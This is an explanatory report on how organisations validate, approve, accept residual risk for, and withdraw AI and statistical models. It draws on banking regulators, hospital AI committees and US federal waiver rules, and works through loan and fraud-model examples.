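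Tests on old data are limited, so some hospitals also run a new tool silently. At Michigan Medicine, a new model can run in the background for six months while clinicians work as before, and then the committee decides whether it is ready for clinical use. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft list of what reviewers should receive, includes results on prospective data and a check against a small, representative group of patients, for instance by reading their charts. A silent run shows whether the predictions come true, but not whether busy nurses respond sensibly to the alerts. A bank could run its loan model silently too, but six months is too short for most defaults to appear, and the bank would not learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

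Then the validators repeat or extend the tests and write their report. Validators at the DTCC companies must be free from influence by the people who develop or operate the model. Canada requires peer review for automated systems at impact levels 2 to 4, with at least one expert consulted at levels 2 and 3 (Government of Canada, 2025). UW Health's arrangement is looser, with a sub-committee for each algorithm that both evaluates it and helps complete the application form. This is practical for a hospital with few data scientists to spare, but some of the people judging the application have helped to write it.

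DTCC's validators rank their findings as high, medium or low, and list the model's limitations and the controls that compensate for them. They also grade each approved model, currently from A to C. The grade reflects how well the developers did their work and reduced the risk. DTCC does not intend it as a verdict on whether the model suits its purpose, though a manager could easily read an A that way.

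A model is easiest to stop at this stage, before customers or patients depend on it. The owner can drop it, and the validators can refuse to finish until the developers supply what is missing. Liao and colleagues report that UW Health stopped one tool before clinical use because it performed poorly. They also report ten deployments, some of which replaced earlier versions of the same tool.

### The committee paper

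Committee members may have twenty minutes for the loan model, and most will not have read the validation report in full. A usable paper contains:

- the intended use and its limits, including uses that are off the table
- the test results beside the thresholds, with the date when the bank set the thresholds
- every open finding, with its severity, a deadline and the person who has to fix it
- the alternatives, including the older model and using no model at all
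- the validators' own recommendation, in their words
- any dissent, with the dissenter's name and reasons

Without the alternatives, members compare the model with an ideal one, or with nothing. In the running example, the lending cap leaves an unexpected loss of $1 million a year. Sending those applicants to loan officers might avoid most of that loss but cost $1.5 million in salaries. Given both figures, members can see why the validators might recommend the cap even though the model failed its test.

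The last two items are on the list because the owner's staff often write the paper. A validators' finding that a system "should not be used for self-employed applicants" can become "some limitations for self-employed applicants" by the time it reaches the meeting. Duke Health's draft has entries for a recommendation with reasons, an assessment of risks and benefits that covers false alarms, missed cases and hallucinations, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool, but none for alternatives or dissent. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 paper on heart diagnostics, recommends that a hospital's oversight body also explicitly approve, among other things, the eligible patients, the data the tool depends on, the route for reporting incidents and the procedure for updates.

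### The decision and its conditions

The committee could decide the loan model's case in five ways:

| Decision | What it would mean for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Approve | The bank uses it for all personal loans. |
| Approve with conditions | The bank uses it for everyone, but lends at most $50 million a year to the self-employed until the developers repair it. |
| Limit the use | The bank uses it for salaried applicants, and loan officers decide the rest. |
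| Defer | The model stays out of service until validators have tested it on data from a recession. |
| Refuse | The bank keeps its older model, and the owner would have to start again with a new proposal. |

The first three leave the bank with some residual risk, which somebody has to accept on the record.

Not every committee has all five options. Michigan Medicine's can only endorse or defer. HealthLeaders, a trade publication, reports that Yale New Haven Health's committee can advance a proposal, send it back for refinement or decline it. A deferral keeps a bad tool out of use as well as a refusal does, but only while the committee is willing to keep deferring. The sponsor can return the next month with small changes, when some members will probably be absent and others tired of reviewing the proposal.

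Conditions are most often the weak point of an approval, because the owner can use the model at once and then has little reason to hurry with the repair. Each condition therefore needs a named person, a deadline, a description of the evidence that would show it has been met, and a consequence for missing the deadline. The best consequence is that the approval expires, because the owner then has to ask for more time and the committee does not have to chase anyone. The PRA expects whoever approves a model to make sure that people act on the validators' recommendations, so the committee should see a list of open conditions at every meeting.

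The DTCC companies let staff use a model for urgent business before validation, but only under a provisional approval of up to six months. In 2022 they relaxed this limit because validation sometimes took longer, partly because outside developers delivered their changes late. The head of model risk management can now extend an approval and only has to notify the chief risk officer, but the total may not exceed one year because SEC rules require the companies to validate these models at least annually. Without such a rule, the companies would probably have allowed further extensions when vendors were late.

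### Quorum, votes and conflicts of interest

Michigan Medicine's committee can vote only if at least six of its nine voting departments are present, and an endorsement needs the support of every voting member in the room. Any department that attends can therefore block a tool by voting no. But up to three departments can be absent, so the committee could endorse a tool without ethics, nursing and quality. The innovation office has a vote, while the hospital's lawyers and compliance staff attend only as guests.

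A bank can follow the CBUAE's rule that most committee members come from outside the business lines and still hold meetings where the business has a majority. For example, if a committee has nine members, five of them outsiders, and a quorum of five, four people from the business and one from risk could hold a valid meeting. The bank can prevent this by also requiring that outsiders form a majority of those present.

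Michigan Medicine's charter has no rule for members whose own department is proposing the tool, so a radiologist may vote on a radiology product. A biased vote in favor does less harm when approval must be unanimous, because any other member can still block the tool. In a committee that decides by majority, that vote could change the result, and the member should at least leave for the vote. Bonuses can also create conflicts. A finance director whose bonus depends on loan growth has an interest in the loan model even without having worked on it.

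The choice of chair matters because the chair sets the agenda and decides when discussion ends. At Yale New Haven Health, the chair is the chief digital health officer, and the members include people who develop and implement AI tools. The members know the subject, but the chair's job is largely to bring in the products they review. At banks, the head of model risk management now typically chairs the highest model governance committee, which was not usual in 2011, according to 2021 slides on the Kansas City Fed's website. This chair isn't promoting a product, but will find it awkward to let members question the validators' work.

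### Who can overrule the committee

In the UAE, deadlocks between business and risk staff go to senior management. In hospitals, it is often less clear who decides. Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute, notes that the final decision to buy and use an AI tool may rest with executives or individual business owners, so a governance body depends on them to take its recommendations seriously. The Mayo Clinic's board for medical software is also advisory. *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions* (Loufek, Vidal and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a body that gives innovators recommendations on regulation and risk, and most of its voting members are practising physicians.

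The Canadian government requires more senior approval for the most serious cases. Depending on the impact level, a system may need approval from the department's deputy head (its top official) or the Treasury Board (a committee of ministers), according to Osler's *Government of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

In 2020, DTCC removed its committees from the decision. Until then, a management committee had to approve models with a medium or high materiality rating, after a specialist model risk committee had recommended them. Now the validation unit alone approves them, and the specialist committee has become an advisory council. The companies argued that the validators had the technical expertise, and the SEC agreed. This is quicker, and no business manager can outvote the validators. But validators are better at judging whether a model predicts well than whether the organisation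 ought to use it for a given purpose. The reporting lines are also a weakness. The head of validation reports to the Group Chief Risk Officer and not to any model owner, but the same officer's department includes the team that owns the margin models, which set how much collateral members must post. The same officer therefore oversees both sides of any disagreement between the two teams.

Anyone who can overrule the committee should rank above both the system's owner and its validators, and should have to put the decision in writing. Otherwise an owner, such as the head of lending, can respond to a refusal by going to a friendly executive.

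### Release

An approval covers one version of a model for one use. Between the vote and the first live decision, technicians may install a newer version or leave the lending cap out of the software. If the cap is recorded only in the minutes, loan officers will exceed it by accident. The bank should program the lending system to send self-employed applicants to a loan officer once lending reaches the $50 million cap.

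The technician who installs the model should have the right to stop the installation if the version differs from the one the committee approved. This may be the most dependable check, since it needs no expertise and nobody has to win an argument in a meeting. Duke Health's process has several checkpoints where a model can be stopped. According to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a 2026 review, the process covered 52 models when its designers published their account of it.

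### Re-approval when the model changes

The DTCC companies validate and approve every material change to a model as if the model were new. The PRA expects banks to define in advance what makes a change material. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to update their impact assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes. An unchanged model can also need a new review. The paper on heart diagnostics lists new devices, a changed patient population and redesigned workflows as reasons to reassess.

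Small changes can add up. Suppose the bank retrains its loan model every quarter and treats a change as minor if accuracy falls by no more than 1 point from the previous version. The model could lose 8 points in two years without the committee hearing of it. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical models that their makers keep updating, avoids this by comparing each version with a fixed reference as well as with a minimum safe level. In a test on a model that predicts sepsis, the sixth version got only conditional approval because the data had drifted between hospitals. The seventh went to clinicians for review because its performance had fallen below the reference. Thresholds like these can sort routine updates between meetings, so the committee sees only those that need judgement.

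They work less well for generative AI. The loan model produces one number, which the bank can eventually check against whether the borrower repaid. A chatbot can produce any text, and a good score on last year's test questions is weak evidence of how it will perform in a new use. New uses also appear quickly. A bank might buy a language model to summarise loan files, and within a year staff are using it to draft refusal letters and answer customers. Each use can go wrong in its own way, so it makes more sense to approve each use than the language model once.

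The vendor replaces the model on its own schedule, so the bank may have to choose between a version it hasn't tested and no service. It can improve its position somewhat by negotiating for notice of changes and a period in which the old version stays available, and by running its own fixed set of tests on each new version. A small bank may not get these terms. According to the paper on heart diagnostics, the hospital must keep its own record of which version it is running, even when the vendor supplies the updates.

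Agents make it harder for committees to keep up with the systems they must review. *The VIBE-HI framework*, a 2026 paper on software that health workers build with AI, reports that Epic, a large supplier of hospital records systems, announced a tool in March 2026 that lets any staff member at a health system set up an agent without writing code. The same paper cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 29% had enforced policies for keeping an inventory of their AI. Michigan Medicine's committee meets for an hour and a half each month, so at half an hour per proposal it could consider 36 a year.

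Committees therefore have to approve most proposals after a lighter review. At the Mayo Clinic, regulatory experts spend about 30 minutes on most tools that staff build, and only those that may count as regulated medical devices get a full review, which often takes about two weeks. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, an online handbook for academic hospitals, lets administrative tools such as scheduling software go ahead once the committee has been notified.

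A committee could approve a class of agents at once, such as those that read records and draft text for a person to check. An agent would then need new approval when it gets access to new data or permission to do something new, like sending a letter instead of drafting it. This works only if the software enforces the permissions, because a committee is otherwise unlikely to hear about a breach. Traditionally, clinicians, patients and relatives are the ones who notice safety problems, and Duke-Margolis' *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026) warns that existing monitoring has difficulty detecting those that AI causes.

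## What does it mean to accept residual risk, and who signs?

Accepting a residual risk means that someone with authority agrees to tolerate one stated fault and take responsibility for it. This is separate from approving the model for use, but committees often do both in a single vote, and the details of the acceptance tend to get lost. If the secretary writes only that the model passed with "known limitations", a year later nobody can tell which limitations the members knew about or who agreed to them.

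Approving a model and accepting its remaining risk can also happen at different times. If monitoring reveals a fault eight months after a model goes into service, nobody is asking for approval, but someone still has to repair the model, stop it or accept the risk. If nobody does, the organisation continues to run the risk even though nobody has signed for it.

Good testing doesn't remove the need to accept residual risk. The Federal Reserve warns in its 2026 guidance that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

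### Reduce, transfer, avoid or accept

Suppose a lender's credit model decides 400,000 applications a year, 20,000 of them from people with little credit history. The model wrongly declines 6% of that group, who would have repaid, compared with 3% of other applicants. This fault harms 600 extra people a year, because the model wrongly declines 1,200 people in the group instead of the 600 it would decline at 3%.

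The lender can *reduce* the risk by having loan officers review the group's applications. This costs $25 a case, or $500,000 a year, and removes 80% of the excess, which leaves 120 people.

The lender can *transfer* some of the risk by buying insurance or getting the model's vendor to promise to cover legal costs. That protects the lender's money but doesn't help the people it turns down.

It can *avoid* the risk by not using the model, at least for this group. Whether that helps anyone depends on what the lender does instead. If it stops lending to people with little credit history, it avoids the model's 1,200 mistakes but turns away all 20,000 applicants.

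The lender has to *accept* whatever risk is left after these steps. The committee also needs to know what would happen if it refused the model. Suppose the lender would then keep an older model that wrongly declines 7% of people with little credit history and 4% of everyone else. The table gives yearly rates.

| Option | Extra wrong declines among people with little credit history | All wrong declines | Cost of review |
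|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the new model and keep the older one | 600 | 16,600 | None |
| Approve the new model and accept the whole excess | 600 | 12,600 | None |
| Approve it with human review, for six months | 120 | 12,120 | $500,000 |

Refusing the new model would leave the gap between the groups as wide as before and result in 4,000 more people being wrongly declined overall than approving it would. A committee that studied only the new model's faults would miss this.

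Human review costs about $1,040 for each wrong decline it prevents. The six-month expiry limits the harm if the estimates are off, because the lender would spend $250,000 and wrongly decline about 60 extra people before someone had to decide again. By then the developers might have repaired the model. If the committee accepted the whole excess with no end date, the lender could wrongly decline 3,000 extra people over five years without anyone reviewing the decision.

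The third option is the best of these, though members should ask whether the lender could do it more cheaply. Wrong declines occur only among people the model declines, so the lender could review just those. If the model declines 8,000 of the 20,000, that would cost $200,000. However, a loan officer who knows the model declined someone may be inclined to agree with it, so the lender would have to test whether the review still removed 80% of the excess.

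### The acceptance record

If the committee chooses the third option, somebody should fill in a record like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| The risk in plain words | The model wrongly declines people with little credit history twice as often as other applicants. |
| Size and uncertainty | About 120 extra people a year after human review; probably between 60 and 180. |
| Who bears it | Applicants with little credit history, many of them young or new to the country. The lender loses some profit. |
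| Safeguards | Loan officers review every application from the group. |
| Reasons | The older model makes more mistakes in both groups. Developers expect to finish a repair within six months. |
| Signatory | The committee's chair, by name, with the date. |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027. After that, the software sends the group's applications to loan officers without a model score. |
| Events that reopen the decision | The estimate rises above 180 people a year; the group grows beyond 30,000 applicants; the review queue exceeds one week; the developers release a new version. |

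The second field is hard to fill in accurately, because a lender never finds out whether the people it declined would have repaid. It can estimate this by approving a small random sample of them, or by buying data on how they repaid other lenders. Either way, the 6% is uncertain. If the true figure lies between 4.5% and 7.5%, the excess before review is between 300 and 900 people, and review reduces it to between 60 and 180. A signatory who sees only "120" will think the estimate is more precise than it is.

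The record of a risk acceptance needs a person's name because a committee can't reliably explain its decision two years later. Members leave, and those who remain may remember having doubts.

The expiry date, like the conditions on an approval, needs a consequence. Here, the lender can no longer use the model for this group after that date. The reopening events matter because a safeguard can fail well before June. For example, if applications double and the loan officers start approving the model's answers in bulk, the 80% figure no longer holds.

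Requests to renew a risk acceptance deserve more suspicion than first requests. The PRA applies this idea to post-model adjustments, which are corrections that staff make by hand to a model's output, such as adding a percentage point to every predicted default rate. It expects banks to set triggers that require validation and repair when an adjustment lasts too long, and to ask whether repeated adjustments for the same fault mean the model's design is wrong. It also wants managers to see results with and without the adjustment, so they know how much they rely on it. A committee could treat risk acceptances similarly and require a more senior signature for each renewal.

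The PRA also counts it as an exception when staff use a model outside its intended purpose. This can happen with a model that passed every initial check, so the lender needs a record for that case too.

### Adding up the acceptances

Risks that are each reasonable to accept may be too high when combined. Suppose the lender has fifteen acceptances in force, for different models, and each carries a 2% chance of a serious incident in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of them leads to a serious incident in a given year is 0.98^15, or about 74%. The lender therefore has about a 26% chance of at least one serious incident in a year, and about a 60% chance over three years.

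Fifteen managers could each accept a 2% yearly chance of a serious incident, well within their limits, without anyone agreeing to the combined 26%. The lender needs someone to keep a single list of acceptances and report the total to the board. If the board will tolerate at most a 10% yearly chance, it has room for five such acceptances. A sixth would bring the total to about 11%, so the committee would have to close an existing one first.

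The risks are often not independent. The Federal Reserve counts shared data, assumptions and methods as part of aggregate risk, because one error can affect several models at once. In the extreme case, all fifteen models might depend on the same credit bureau data feed, and the 2% might be the chance that the feed goes wrong. The chance of any incident in a year would then fall from 26% to 2%, but the lender would have fifteen incidents together. If the risks were independent, the chance of even three in the same year would be only about 0.3%. A lender that could survive one or two incidents should therefore worry more about the shared feed. The list should show what each model depends on as well as the size of each risk, because the sizes alone won't reveal a shared feed.

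The record of accepted risks should also show who bears each one. People with little credit history may also do badly under the lender's fraud model and its model for setting credit limits. If so, three committees or signatories might each accept a small harm to the same people.

### Who may sign

Organisations usually let junior people sign for small risks and require more senior people for larger ones. The invented lender might use a scale like this:

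| Residual risk in a year | Who signs |
|---|---|
| No customers wrongly declined, and less than $100,000 in losses | Model owner and a risk manager from outside the business line |
| Up to 200 customers wrongly declined, or $1 million in losses | Chair of the model risk committee, after a vote |
| Up to 1,000 customers wrongly declined, or $5 million in losses | Chief risk officer, who informs the board's risk committee |
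| More than that | Nobody, unless the board changes its risk appetite |

On this scale, the chair could sign for the excess that remains after human review, but the chief risk officer would have to sign for the whole excess of 600. The lender should use the upper end of each estimate, here 180 and 900. Otherwise the model's owner could avoid needing a more senior signature by choosing an optimistic figure.

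The scale includes the number of people affected as well as money because the lender's own losses can be small when the harm to customers is large. If the lender makes $300 on each good loan, 600 wrong declines a year cost it $180,000. If the scale measured only money, a manager with a $1 million limit could sign for that risk.

The model's owner should sign, because the owner knows the model and will have to carry out the safeguards. But the owner also has an interest in the model's profits, while the harm falls mostly on others or appears after the owner has changed jobs, so a second person without that interest should sign too. Validators are a poor choice for the second signatory, because the PRA wants them to have no stake in whether a model gets approved. A validator who had signed for a fault would find it awkward to report the next year that the fault was worse than expected.

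The US government has taken a different view. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out its current rules for how federal agencies use AI in memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose officials who answer for the results of the programme that uses the AI, as a model's owner would in a bank.

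The head of a benefits programme can be a good person to accept a system's remaining risk, because they know what happens to claimants when the system is down, while an official three levels up may sign whatever arrives. OMB also wants agencies to move faster, and each extra signature takes time. It requires someone in the agency who did not help develop the system to review the impact assessment, a document on the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The person accepting the risk must receive the reviewer's comments before signing, but can disagree and sign anyway, and OMB doesn't require a second signature. This seems too weak for the riskiest systems. Sending the decision up a level whenever the reviewer objects would add little burden.

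### When other people bear the risk

At the lender, the chair signs to accept the residual risk, but the applicants who get turned down bear it, even though "accept" suggests taking a risk on oneself. Those applicants didn't agree to the error rate, and most will never hear of it.

Suppose that, in the example, a borrower whom the lender wrongly declines takes a loan elsewhere and pays $1,200 more in interest. Human review prevents 480 wrong declines a year, which is worth $144,000 in profit to the lender and $576,000 to the borrowers. The review costs $500,000. A lender that counted only its own gains would reject it, although the total benefit is $720,000. That decision could be perfectly documented and signed at the right level.

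Nobody can ask 400,000 applicants for consent, and someone has to decide. Waiting for agreement would mean keeping the older model, which wrongly declines more people. But this justifies the signature only if the signatory gave weight to the applicants' losses. The new model can also benefit some people while wrongly declining others.

A second reply, that the law protects people from the worst outcomes, is only partly right. Illegal discrimination remains illegal even if a committee signs off on it, and a deployer under the EU AI Act may have to suspend a system even if its committee objects. But having little credit history is not in itself a protected characteristic, and many harmful errors break no law.

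Appeals go further because they give the person affected some power over the result. OMB requires agencies to offer timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and to let the public comment on high-impact systems. Agencies have applied this unevenly. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the State Department published no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) marked the appeal process for an airport screening tool as not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling. People also can't appeal unless they know a system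 has wronged them, and a declined borrower usually assumes their application was poor.

Someone can still sign despite the objection, but it shows that signatories impose risks as well as accept them, and should justify the decision by its effects on the people who bear those risks. That is the main reason to record who those people are and to count them when setting limits. Publishing the decision would also help, because outsiders could then dispute it. Companies almost never publish these decisions, but US agencies have to publish some of theirs.

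### Waivers in the US government

OMB's strictest rules in M-25-21 cover "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses such a system must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback from the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, after which they had to safely stop using any high-impact AI that fell short, unless they had a waiver.

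Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the officer may not delegate the decision to anyone more junior. The officer must find in writing that, for the specific system, meeting the requirement would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, confirm each year that the waiver is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. OMB sets no limit on the number of renewals.

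The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. Even for systems that an agency may keep secret, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the agency to publish how many have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each.

This is better than most corporate practice, because a named office makes the decision, gives reasons and must revisit it every year. The weakness is that the officer's job also includes promoting AI in the agency. Some agencies have tightened the terms. According to National Law Review, the National Archives lets its officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances".

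An agency can also avoid the requirements without a waiver. Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. For uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as screening job applicants, an official can determine that the AI isn't a principal basis for the decision. The official must document this for the chief AI officer, and the agency should publish a summary, but nobody has to renew the determination every year.

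The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has made that route look easy. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* tells agencies that a high-impact hiring tool must meet the requirements or its managers must request a waiver. But according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM also said that tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably aren't high-impact.

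### What agencies did by the deadline

Agencies granted almost no waivers. In April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 of them how they had met the deadline. Most had published nothing about waivers, and FedScoop described only one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the Department of Energy. The department had waived independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. It had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool shouldn't have needed a waiver.

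Agencies stopped few systems, as far as their public statements show. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to development or retired them, and filled in the safeguard entries for the 90 it kept running. The State Department retired one that had been a pilot. DHS retired three by July, including an immigration tool called Hurricane Score, which rated people's risk of absconding from one to five. The agencies didn't say that missing safeguards were the reason for stopping these eight. The Department of Labor and NASA also said they had paused or removed uses that fell short, but didn't give numbers.

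Eight is a small share of the 445 high-impact uses that Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted in the 2025 inventories, which agencies published before the deadline. More than 85% of the uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on safeguards. Presumably some agencies had done the work without reporting it, and others finished by the deadline.

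OMB's rules required agencies that hadn't met the requirements for a high-impact AI use to get a waiver or stop, but several did neither. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use hadn't met all the requirements either. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that in January the FBI had completed none of the required safeguards for its nine deployed high-impact uses. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, missed the April deadline and still had not published an update by late August.

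Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did so for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the government's consolidated list had 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test could be a loophole, because such systems usually inform a human decision and it is hard to tell how much they influence it.

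Some of the relabelling was probably right, since it is odd to call an office assistant high-impact. Brookings also found that 85% of the uses flagged by the previous administration kept the stricter label, among those it could match across both years. The unexplained changes are more worrying. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved its licence plate tool back to a pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025.

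Waivers may be rare partly because they take more work than the other routes. An official who wants one must persuade the chief AI officer, who must then defend the decision to OMB and the public every year. Relabelling a system takes one document, and missing the deadline seems to have brought agencies little beyond some bad press.

The previous administration's rules had produced the opposite result. They gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt similar safeguards, but OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* shows that 206 of the 227 uses then listed as affecting rights or safety received one. OMB considered each agency's reasons, its plan for limiting risk in the meantime, and whether refusal would interrupt critical services. But because about nine in ten uses received an extension, the list of extensions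 didn't help anyone find the dangerous ones. In April 2025, before a one-year extension would have expired, the new administration replaced the rules and gave agencies another 365 days.

DHS has since widened its waiver power. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the revised policy allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. One of those bans forbids officers to arrest or search people based solely on AI output. The chief AI officer must consult the relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons for a waiver. MeriTalk mentions no expiry date or duty to publish, although OMB's rules still apply to waivers of OMB requirements. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the change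 has alarmed experts.

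## How is a model ordered out of production?

A signed risk acceptance is based on an estimate, and a model in service can turn out to be worse than estimated or get worse. Someone then has to order a change to a system that staff and customers already use. This is harder than refusing a new model, because something else has to do the model's work as soon as it stops.

### Four kinds of order

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whether to release or block 10,000 suspicious card payments a day. If the model starts making mistakes, the committee, or someone acting for it, could give any of four orders:

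| Order | What it would mean for the fraud model | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the use | The model keeps deciding domestic payments, and staff decide foreign ones. | Staff know which cases go wrong. |
| Suspend | The model stops, and staff decide every payment while engineers look for the fault. | The fault could be anywhere, or its cause is unknown. |
| Return to an earlier version (a "rollback") | Last month's version takes over. | The fault arrived with an update. |
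| Decommission | The model comes out of service for good. | Nobody can repair it at a reasonable cost, or nobody needs it any more. |

A rollback is often the cheapest of these, but it only fixes a fault that came from the model. If fraudsters have changed their methods, the earlier version will probably do even worse, because its developers built it with data on older fraud.

Limits can come earliest. The PRA wants banks to consider them when a serious breach of a model's performance limits is merely likely.

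A suspension needs an end date, on which the committee either restores or decommissions the model. Otherwise the model can stay suspended for a year while its owner hopes for a repair and the staff doing the model's work have no permanent budget.

According to Mondaq's *Model risk governance for financial institutions*, Canada's Guideline E-23 expects institutions that decommission a model to tell the people affected, keep the retired model as a benchmark or fallback, watch for effects on other systems, and work out what else a third party's model requires. Keeping the old model as a fallback makes sense if the bank replaced it with a better one, but a model retired for approving fraud should be kept only for comparison. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework*, a 2026 proposal for health agencies, says they should also plan how to transfer the system's data and write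 down what they learned.

### From the alarm to the restart

The committee should decide what will trigger a withdrawal before the model goes into service, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) reports that the Canadian guideline calls for monitoring standards with breach thresholds, contingency plans and a procedure for escalating problems. For a medical model, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* suggests triggers such as more false alarms, important missed cases and unacceptable gaps between patient groups.

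Staff can also predict some faults. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine, lists changes that can make a medical model fail, such as a new laboratory test, a new set of diagnosis codes, or an update to the records software that alters what a variable means. The IT department knows about most of these weeks ahead, so it can warn the committee. With other faults, the first sign is a nurse's or loan officer's feeling that the model has gone wrong. The letter recommends that governance teams make such concerns easy to report and tell the person who raised them what happened. People who hear nothing back will probably not report the next fault.

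Once someone has ordered the stop, engineers cut the model off from live decisions. At the bank, they would send new payments to staff, deal with payments the model has scored but not released, and check the logs for other copies still running. They should save the faulty version and its recent inputs, which investigators will need. An AI agent needs more care because it may be halfway through a job. If it has approved a refund but not paid it, someone has to finish the refund or cancel it.

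The fallback takes over as soon as the model stops running. If the fallback is manual review and a person needs three minutes to judge a payment, 10,000 payments a day take 500 hours of work, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. At $24 an hour, this costs $12,000 a day.

The bank then has to tell customer-service staff why payments are taking longer, and tell anyone who uses the model's scores from what date to distrust them. The law may also require the bank to report to a regulator, as the EU AI Act does when a deployer suspends a high-risk system because of a danger to people.

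Organisations are probably most tempted to skip the review of past decisions, because the emergency seems to be over. Suppose the model last passed a check on Monday morning and the bank stopped it on Thursday morning. Any of the 30,000 decisions in between could be wrong, and checking them all would take 1,500 hours. It would be quicker to run last month's version on the same payments and check only those where the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 5%, staff have 1,500 payments to check, which takes 75 hours. They will miss any mistakes that both versions make, but they can start refunding customers the same week.

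Finally, the committee sets conditions for the model's return. Engineers should have found the cause, since an alarm can stop even if nothing has been repaired. Validators should test the repaired model on cases from the faulty period, and a silent run should show that it works on current cases. One person may stop the model, but the committee should decide whether to restart it, because waiting does much less harm once the fallback is running.

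### The emergency stop

A committee that meets once a month can't be the only body with the power to stop a model. Suppose the fraud model makes 10,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from the usual 1% to 4%, adding 300 errors a day. If staff discover the fault 13 days after a meeting, waiting 17 days for the next one would allow 5,100 extra errors. An emergency meeting two days after the discovery would limit them to 600, and giving someone on duty the power to stop the model within four hours would limit them to 50.

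The committee should therefore delegate the emergency stop to a named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays. This person should be able to limit, suspend or roll back the model without anyone else's approval, and should not report to the model's owner. The owner should also be able to stop the model, but not to cancel someone else's stop. Decommissioning can stay with the committee, since that decision can wait for the next meeting once the model is off.

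The person on duty will sometimes stop a model that has nothing wrong with it. At the bank, a false alarm that lasts three days costs $36,000 in staff time, so the committee should review each stop quickly, say within three working days. The stop should stay in force until the committee lifts it, because if it lapsed whenever the committee failed to meet, an owner could end it by being unavailable.

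Few organisations seem ready to order a model out of production. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals and found that 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought longer. *The AI security gap*, ISACA's article on the same poll, reports that only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. The estimates of an hour or less are probably too optimistic, because most of them can't have been tested.

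### Stopping a model on suspicion

The person on duty will rarely be sure that the model is at fault. A simple rule is to suspend the model when the probability of a fault, multiplied by the daily harm a fault would cause, exceeds the daily cost of the fallback.

Suppose each wrong decision costs the bank or a customer $200 on average. If the model is faulty, its 300 extra errors a day cost $60,000, while the fallback costs $12,000 a day. The bank should suspend the model when the probability of a fault is above 12,000 / 60,000, or 20%. At 30%, the expected cost of leaving it on is $18,000 a day, so suspending it saves $6,000 a day on average. At 10%, the expected cost is $6,000, less than the cost of the fallback, so the bank should leave the model running while it investigates.

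If the threshold for stopping a model is 20%, four in five stops made at that level will be unnecessary. Managers need to accept this in advance, because if they reprimand the person on duty after the first false alarm, the next person will wait until nearly certain.

The probability can come from a daily check. Say staff re-examine 200 of the model's decisions every day and would expect two errors if the model is sound and eight if it has the fault. Suppose they put the chance of the fault at 1% before looking. If they find six errors, the chance rises to about 10%, which isn't enough for a stop. If they find seven, it rises to about 30%. The bank can therefore instruct the person on duty to stop the model at seven or more errors. A sound model would reach seven on only one or two days a year. A faulty one would reach it about two times in three on the first day, and nine times in ten within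 two days.

The cost of the fallback includes the harm from its own mistakes. If tired staff get 2% of payments wrong, they make 100 more errors a day than a sound model would, which adds $20,000 of harm. The fallback then costs $32,000 a day, and the threshold rises to 53%. A bad fallback is a reason to leave a suspect model running, so the bank can reduce the harm from future faults by improving the fallback now.

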